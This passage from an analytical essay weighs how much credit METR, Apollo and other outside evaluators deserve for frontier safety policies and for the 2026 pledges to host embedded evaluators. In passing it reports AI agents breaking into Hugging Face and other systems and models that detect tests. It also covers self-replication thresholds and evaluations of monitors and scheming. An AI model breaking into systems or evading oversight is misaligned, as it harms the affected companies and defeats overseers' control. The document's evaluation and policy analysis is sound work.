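| Anthropic | Named ARC Evals as originator (4); Karnofsky describes a pitch (1.5) | 72% | 4 months | 2.9 months |
| OpenAI | Linked to ARC Evals' proposal without naming it (1.5); pointed to its own earlier board (0.7) | 31% | 3 months | 0.9 months |
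| Google DeepMind | Thanked METR by name (2.5); published just before the Seoul summit (0.7) | 43% | 3 months | 1.3 months |

The three results would be 51, 16 and 24 percent with a starting probability of 15 percent, and 86, 51 and 64 percent with a starting probability of 50 percent. A skeptic could also argue that Anthropic's credit deserves a ratio of only 2, because Christiano was a trustee and because naming a respected nonprofit made the policy look better vetted. That would lower Anthropic's result from 72 percent to 56 percent.

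The delays are harder to defend than the probabilities. Four months is a compromise, since Anthropic might have published something within about a month anyway, when the British government wanted policies for its summit, or might have waited eight months, until Seoul. But if British officials got the idea from ARC Evals, they might not have asked for policies that autumn without it. If the delay would then have been a year, the expected effect on Anthropic would triple to almost nine months.

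For OpenAI, the evidence barely changes the starting probability, because it fits two explanations. OpenAI may have borrowed the idea and preferred not to name the source, or it may have been building its own framework and linked to ARC Evals out of courtesy.

METR and Anthropic can both be right to claim credit for the frontier safety policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If METR, then called ARC Evals, persuaded Anthropic to adopt its policy, and Anthropic's example persuaded the other two companies, then both were necessary for those companies' policies.

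### What the policies contain and how they spread

ARC Evals most clearly influenced the tests for whether a model can acquire resources and copy itself without human help. Anthropic consulted Christiano and ARC Evals on these tests, and a model that succeeded at half the tasks would have triggered its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI used ARC Evals' phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" in its October 2023 update. Google DeepMind's first autonomy threshold describes a model that can pay for and run copies of itself on rented hardware. But ARC had tested GPT-4 for this ability before the proposal, and companies had told the White House they would test for self-replication. The three companies might therefore have included such tests without the proposal, though perhaps not without ARC's earlier work.

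At Anthropic this influence faded quickly. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024, 13 months after adopting the replication threshold, the company turned it into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing but no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards. It had concluded that the abilities it first listed didn't justify ASL-3 protection.

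The proposed content also spread less widely than the count of twelve policies suggests. ARC Evals had proposed that developers should name in their policies the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue, and say whether they would pause if their protections fell behind. In its own comparison, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. It found no halting conditions in the policies of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI.

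Three of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul already had detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The other nine policies came later, when four more companies had signed or were about to. The Seoul commitments are the most obvious explanation for those nine, but signing alone was not enough. METR's index of published policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories with no policy. It also lists IBM, which only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

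METR also helped the policies spread by comparing them, writing example drafts and offering to advise companies. To find out how much this mattered, an evaluator could ask the nine later companies which documents they consulted when writing their policies. Many may name Anthropic's policy, since Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, that many companies modeled their frameworks on that policy.

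On the public evidence, ARC Evals and Christiano probably deserve most of the credit for shaping the idea early on. Governments and Anthropic probably deserve more credit than METR for how many companies now have a policy.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. The commitment lasted 29 months. In the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

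Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world might be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME, more bluntly, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic also said its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer studies hadn't shown that the risk was high.

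Many people felt misled. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying, in almost every conversation on the subject, that outsiders should hold the company to the policy. In the post itself, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he accepts that it was easy to think of it as binding and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Because this admission is against his employer's interest, it is good evidence that the impression was widespread.

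Some effects survived. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so hard to misuse for this without something very much like the policy. He has an interest in saying so, since he helped to develop the idea, but he adds that he is "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the effort. He also worries that the policy drew attention away from more ordinary security work. If he is right about the classifiers, they are a better example of METR's lasting influence than the pause commitment, because they are a working safeguard that Anthropic still uses.

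### Whether METR should answer for the weakening

METR never took on the job of enforcing Anthropic's policy, and said in 2024 that it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. Anthropic's leaders decided on the change in 2026. Unless METR encouraged it or could have stopped it, blaming METR would repeat the usual mistake of crediting a group with everything that follows its work.

METR's share of the credit should still shrink. If a funder valued the 2023 policy mainly for its pause commitment and expected that commitment to last ten years, about three-quarters of the expected value disappeared in February 2026. Williams and Freund were less alarmed than some others because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. That view is reasonable, but anyone who holds it, including a group claiming credit for the policy, should also have given little credit for the commitment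 in 2023.

METR bears more responsibility for flaws in the design. ARC Evals assumed that tests would give a fairly clear warning before a model became too dangerous. Karnofsky now says it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to protect people and late enough to persuade governments. But ARC Evals cautioned at the time that the science of such tests was very new and might not produce reliable warnings.

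But Anthropic's original commitment was in one respect stricter than what ARC Evals had proposed. ARC Evals would have let a developer keep scaling if competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic broadened the exception in its second version, bringing the policy closer to ARC Evals' proposal, so the extra strictness was gone well before the 2026 revision.

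Williams and Freund feared that some other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding risk reports like Anthropic's new ones. By July 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index had found that four companies had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. This doesn't prove that any of them followed Anthropic, but if Anthropic wants credit for other companies' policies in 2023, by the same reasoning it is partly responsible for what they copied from it later.

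### Whether voluntary policies displaced regulation

The most serious possible harm is that voluntary policies made governments less willing to pass laws. Readers worried about this in 2023, and ARC Evals edited its proposal a month after publication to say that it didn't intend such policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future." Christiano took the same position in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. Other critics objected to the approach itself. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* predicted that it would do harm by default and proposed starting from established risk management methods.

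ARC Evals' effect may have differed from what it intended. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks of this kind, and Williams and Freund consider the companies' policies a foundation for those rules. The policies clearly didn't prevent all regulation, but they may have made it milder. California's law requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets the developer define its own danger thresholds. Without company policies to build on, legislators might have set stricter thresholds themselves or passed nothing.

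Even a small chance of either effect could outweigh the estimates above. Suppose one month of a strict law covering every developer is worth ten months of a single developer's policy. A 5 percent chance that voluntary policies delayed such a law by a year would be an expected loss equivalent to 6 months (0.05 × 12 × 10), more than the combined expected gains of 5.1 at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A 5 percent chance that the policies brought the law forward by a year would more than double METR's credit. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell these two cases apart, so an evaluator should report the effect on companies separately from the effect on laws.

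### The evidence that would change the estimate most

The most useful missing documents would be Anthropic's earliest draft of its policy and its correspondence with Christiano and ARC Evals from before September 2023. If a draft that contained a conditional pause and predated any contact about the idea is ten times as likely to exist when the claim about Anthropic is false as when it is true, finding one would lower the claim's probability from 72 percent to 20. If an executive wrote in an email that Anthropic had no plans for such a policy until ARC Evals suggested one, the ratio might be 10 in the other direction, which would raise the probability from 72 percent to 96.

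Testimony from someone who drafted the first version of the policy at Anthropic would also help. Karnofsky can describe what he and METR hoped to achieve in 2023, but he wasn't at the company when it decided to adopt the policy. The best witness would be an employee who opposed the pause commitment and remembers who argued for it.

The British government's papers might matter more for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If officials' early drafts cite ARC Evals, METR should get some credit for the government's pressure on companies, and the estimated delays should be longer. If officials developed the approach before they heard of ARC Evals, both estimates should fall. A journalist could request the papers under freedom of information law, though officials might withhold some of them.

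## A worked case: who is responsible for embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. On September 12, 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host such evaluators, and by mid-November each company had announced its first arrangements. Outside groups had been asking for deeper access for more than two years. But OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company that summer, politicians were discussing regulation, and the two developers were competing for the same customers and staff.

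There is less public evidence about this case than about frontier safety policies. Nobody who took part in the decisions has published an account as frank as Karnofsky's, and most of the people who could write one still have jobs or contracts that depend on the new arrangements.

### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Apollo Research promotes a joint paper arguing that auditors need to look inside models |
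| January 17, 2025 | METR argues that testing models before public release is not enough |
| February to March 2026 | METR studies AI agents at four developers, and one of its researchers tests Anthropic's monitors from the inside |
| July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its own models |
| July to August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research investigate on site at OpenAI |
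| August 12, 2026 | METR begins an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic |
| September 12, 2026 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promise to host embedded evaluators |
| September 29, 2026 | Companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| October 15, 2026 | Anthropic announces that a METR team has started work |
| November 16, 2026 | OpenAI announces agreements with four organizations |

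The early proposals differ from what the companies later promised. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls for methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) made a similar case and discussed how to do this remotely without exposing the developer's secrets. An auditor could have most of this access without entering the developer's offices. METR's argument from January 2025 is closer to what the companies promised, because catching problems before release requires seeing the model while the developer is still training or using it.

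*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) identifies METR's work on Anthropic's monitors in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One person worked on it for three weeks. The second was the investigation at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood spent six days on site. Both happened before either company's chief executive promised anything. In May, Apollo Research (2026) argued that outsiders needed deeper access because models were increasingly able to detect tests.

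The Accord came 17 days after the two pledges, so it can't have prompted them unless the companies already knew what would be in it. Charnock and colleagues cite the pledges, so their paper can only have affected what came afterwards.

Another candidate is the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had left Anthropic that week with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and that several current employees supported the warning. This may have affected when Amodei published, but it probably didn't give Anthropic the idea, because METR had already been working there for a month. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), published six days after the pledge, says that Anthropic and the consulting firm each expect to invest at least $1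 billion in this area over five years. Companies seldom agree on a deal that large in six days, so the planning probably began in August or earlier.

The executives' posts on X also show the order of events on September 12. An open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to the posts, and each post's ID number encodes the time it went up. Amodei posted at about 10 a.m. Eastern time, Elon Musk an hour later, and Altman an hour and a half after Musk. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind posted that evening, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft the next afternoon.

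### How the two developers explain the change

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down AI development and proposes embedded evaluators as the first step. One reason is that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. The other is the break-in at Hugging Face, which Amodei thinks every developer should treat as if it had happened to them. Amodei introduces the idea of embedded evaluators with METR as an example and bank supervisors as a precedent, but doesn't say who suggested it to Anthropic.

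The second reason, the break-in, isn't entirely separate from METR's influence, because METR helped establish what had happened. Amodei describes OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" and links those words to METR's investigation.

In October, Anthropic cited both its own pledge and the Accord, and said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions. A month later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally" and that the Accord had advocated similar steps for the industry. A reader could conclude that the government had followed Anthropic, and the dates allow this, but officials may have been drafting the Accord long before September 12.

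Amodei also thinks recruiting leads other companies to copy Anthropic. Amodei asks new recruits who turned down other companies to tell those companies which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that the companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, Anthropic would deserve some of the credit for OpenAI's evaluators. The explanation is plausible, but Amodei calls the practice "X" and doesn't name a company that changed, so nobody can check it.

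OpenAI explains its program differently. As Mowshowitz noticed, its November announcement cites the Accord but not Altman's pledge. NPR's report on the program quotes three people from OpenAI, including Altman, and none of them mentions the pledge in the quoted remarks.

Mowshowitz takes the omission as a sign that OpenAI is backing away from a stronger promise. A more innocent explanation is that companies would rather cite a formal agreement with the White House than a post on X, but Anthropic cited both of its promises. The Accord's promise is also much easier to keep, since it requires a partnership with independent auditors or evaluators, while Altman offered "employee-like access." Transluce, one of OpenAI's four partners, says its own access is not comparable to that.

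The omission is therefore fairly good evidence of which promise OpenAI wants people to judge it by, but weak evidence of why OpenAI has a program, because Altman had promised one before the Accord existed. OpenAI similarly cited its 2023 framework when it reported on its later Seoul commitments.

### What the evaluators say about their own part

Apollo and METR could both have claimed some credit for the pledges, but in their writing from that period they mostly credited the companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) begins with the call by company leaders in September. The day before, Apollo had attributed the case against last-minute testing to "multiple people and organizations." One of the links in that passage leads to the paper on black-box access, which Apollo had helped write, though it didn't mention its role there.

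On July 28, more than six weeks before the pledges, METR published a proposal on the access outsiders would need to investigate incidents like the one at OpenAI. METR could easily have presented the proposal later as the source of the pledges. Instead, a member of its policy staff joined more than 100 others in signing the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which opens by saying that the signatories were encouraged by the companies' call for embedded evaluators.

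This modesty doesn't show that the groups had no influence. When the letter came out on September 18, several of the signatories' organizations hoped to negotiate access, and a company is more likely to invite a group that praises its decision than one that claims to have caused it.

### Three explanations and their predictions

One explanation is that outside groups supplied the idea and the design. A second is that the summer's incidents determined the timing. A third is that politics and competition made the companies commit. All three could be partly true, but they predict different things.

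| Explanation | Dates | Wording | Differences between the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside groups supplied the idea and design | Proposals and trials come before the pledges | Developers use the groups' terms | The developer with closer ties to the groups goes first and further |
| Incidents supplied the timing | Little happens before July, and much soon after | Pledges cite the incidents | The developer with the worse incident goes first or further |
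| Politics and competition supplied the commitment | Pledges follow each other closely, or follow political events | Developers echo each other or cite the government | One leads, and the other promises the same but delivers less |

The timing is consistent with outside groups being responsible, but this is weak evidence because they had been publishing proposals for years. The developers' behavior is stronger evidence. Before the pledge, METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, tested its monitors and started a long assessment there. Anthropic was then the first developer to promise embedded evaluators, and it has given more access than other developers.

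In the public documents, "employee-like" access appears first in Amodei's essay. Charnock and colleagues then used the same phrase, and Apollo wrote of "employee-equivalent" access. The outside groups therefore seem to have taken the wording from the developer, unless they had already used it in private.

For the details of one project, though, influence probably ran from Apollo Research to OpenAI. On October 1, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that any developer should be able to make about its models. One was "Subversion was not incentivized during training." Six weeks later, OpenAI listed the four claims that Apollo would assess, starting with "Training did not incentivize subversion." The other three also match closely and appear in the same order. Apollo and OpenAI had worked together before and may have been discussing the project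 in October, so the list could be partly OpenAI's, but Apollo very likely shaped the scope of its own pilot.

Outside groups had less success with the design as a whole. Charnock and colleagues recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Anthropic had promised ongoing access before their paper appeared, and OpenAI chose fixed-length pilots with at least two of its partners. AI safety groups didn't originate the idea of on-site assessors either, since regulators already use them in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

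**Incidents.** Amodei cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, and the pledges came about two months after it. A week after the break-in, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quoted Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, who wrote that a smart misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. The break-in changed the argument for earlier testing by providing an example of this risk, which had previously only been forecast.

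But METR was working inside Anthropic in March, so the incidents can't explain why the practice began. If they were the cause, OpenAI should have gone first, since its incident was worse, but it made its promise second and has offered less. Someone could argue that a company with a worse incident has more to hide, but then the explanation would fit whichever company had gone first, so comparing the two couldn't test it.

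**Politics and competition.** This explanation fits OpenAI best. Altman made his pledge two and a half hours after Amodei's post. That is long enough to write a post but not to plan a program, although Altman may have seen the essay in advance. Tomek Korbak, who was METR's contact at OpenAI until the company dismissed him, later called the pledge "an awkward overpromise." Korbak has a grievance, but he was well placed to know whether anyone had been preparing for such a program. The narrower pilots and the reference to the Accord are what one would expect if OpenAI had publicly matched a rival's promise and then had to decide what it could accept.

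Anthropic's decision is harder to explain this way. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower race. A leader has reason to want everyone to slow down, and outside evaluators may reassure investors, but they can also embarrass a company at a bad moment. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR wrote that the company's models had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. A company interested only in publicity would have chosen an evaluator less likely to publish such a finding. But METR also reported that day that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which may have pleased some investors.

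Taken together, outside groups and the incidents explain Anthropic's decision fairly well, while OpenAI's looks mostly like a response to Anthropic.

### A provisional estimate

The claim to test is that without outside groups' earlier arguments and trials, a developer would have started hosting embedded evaluators later or not at all. Indirect influence counts, as it did for frontier safety policies. The starting probability is again 30 percent.

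For Anthropic, the main evidence is that METR had already worked inside the company and that Amodei named it as an example of an embedded evaluator. This evidence seems about three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Amodei's use of METR's investigation multiplies the odds by 1.3, and the lack of credit for the idea multiplies them by 0.8. The resulting probability is 57 percent.

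For OpenAI, it is easier to follow the chain of influence:

1. There is a 57 percent chance that Anthropic's decision depended on outside groups.
2. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that OpenAI's program depended on Anthropic's. It isn't higher because the Accord might have led OpenAI to do something similar anyway. Multiplying the two gives 34 percent.
3. In the other 66 percent of cases, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that outside groups persuaded OpenAI directly, for example during the investigation that summer. This adds 7 percentage points, for a total of 41 percent.

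These figures are rough. Varying the starting probability from 15 to 50 percent and the combined ratio for Anthropic's evidence from 1.5 to 5 gives estimates for Anthropic from 21 to 83 percent. Varying the 60 percent in the second step from 40 to 80 percent and the 10 percent in the third from 5 to 20 percent gives estimates for OpenAI from 13 to 73 percent. A fair summary is "somewhat more likely than not" for Anthropic and "somewhat less likely than not" for OpenAI.

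The length of the delay is even less certain. If Anthropic would otherwise have waited six months, until another incident or a new law forced it to act, the expected effect is 3.4 months. Across delays of three to twelve months and the full range of probabilities, the expected effect could be less than one month or as much as ten. A four-month delay at OpenAI would give an expected effect of 1.6 months, and those months are worth less because the access is narrower.

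The estimates cover outside groups as a whole, so no single group can cite them as its own impact. Nearly all the evidence about Anthropic concerns METR. Apollo's best claim is the smaller one that it shaped the scope of its pilot at OpenAI, which is perhaps 90 percent likely. A donor crediting Apollo with the pledges themselves would need evidence that someone at Anthropic or OpenAI acted on Apollo's arguments before September.

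### Where the two sides' interests meet

Outside evaluators want developers to invite them in, and developers want the public to trust their safety work. Both therefore benefit if people believe that embedded evaluation is important and that the first pilots are a major step. In an article on outside assessments of training runs, Apollo Research explains that a third party can review sensitive material and report only its conclusion, "lending credibility to the developers' claims." Apollo intends to do such assessments itself, so its argument, though it may be right, is in effect also a sales pitch that offers developers legitimacy.

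Payment strengthens this shared interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic gives up little by saying so while no such fund exists, so the admission is less against its interest than it sounds. METR and Transluce don't accept payment from the developers but depend on them for access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side."

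The parties can therefore exaggerate how much the pilots matter while understating how much outsiders did to bring them about. The companies prefer to say they acted on their own initiative, and evaluators who want access have reason to let them. When both describe the September pledges as the beginning of embedded evaluation, their agreement should count as one piece of evidence. METR had already spent three weeks at Anthropic in March, which contradicts their account.

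Statements that undercut good news deserve more weight. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter wrote that embedded evaluation can't replace wider public transparency, although several of them work for groups that might be hired to do such evaluations. Before its pilot began, Transluce announced that its access fell short of what Altman had promised. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the project. By saying so, Apollo risks not being invited back. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

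### The evidence that would settle it

The most useful document would be whatever Anthropic's executives read before they approved embedded evaluators. If it predates July and mentions METR's work in March, the incidents mattered less than Amodei suggests, and the 57 percent should rise to 80 or more. If it dates from August and mentions only the break-in and the banking precedent, the figure should fall to perhaps 25. Anthropic has no obvious reason to publish it. METR might be able to disclose who proposed the August assessment and when, which would be almost as useful.

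OpenAI's messages from the morning of September 12 would show whether Altman's staff had a plan or were reacting to Amodei. Korbak and the other dismissed employees may be able to describe what the company had been considering, as far as any confidentiality agreements allow.

The Accord's early drafts would show whether officials took the idea of outside evaluators from Amodei's essay, outside groups or somewhere else. White House records generally stay closed to public requests until five years after a president leaves office, so a journalist might have to wait until 2034. Other departments that helped draft the Accord could release their copies much sooner.

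Some evidence should arrive within months. Transluce expected to start in early December and work for six weeks, so its pilot should end around mid-January 2027. It has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo's four months should end around March. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. If OpenAI grants broader access then, without pressure from a new incident or law, it will seem less likely that it only wanted to match Anthropic's promise.

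Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's xAI, whose leaders merely voiced support in September, offer another test. If they admit embedded evaluators only once a law or a government deadline requires it, politics probably matters more than the arguments of outside groups. If one of them starts earlier, whoever is assigning credit should soon ask its staff which documents they used to draft the terms, while they still remember.
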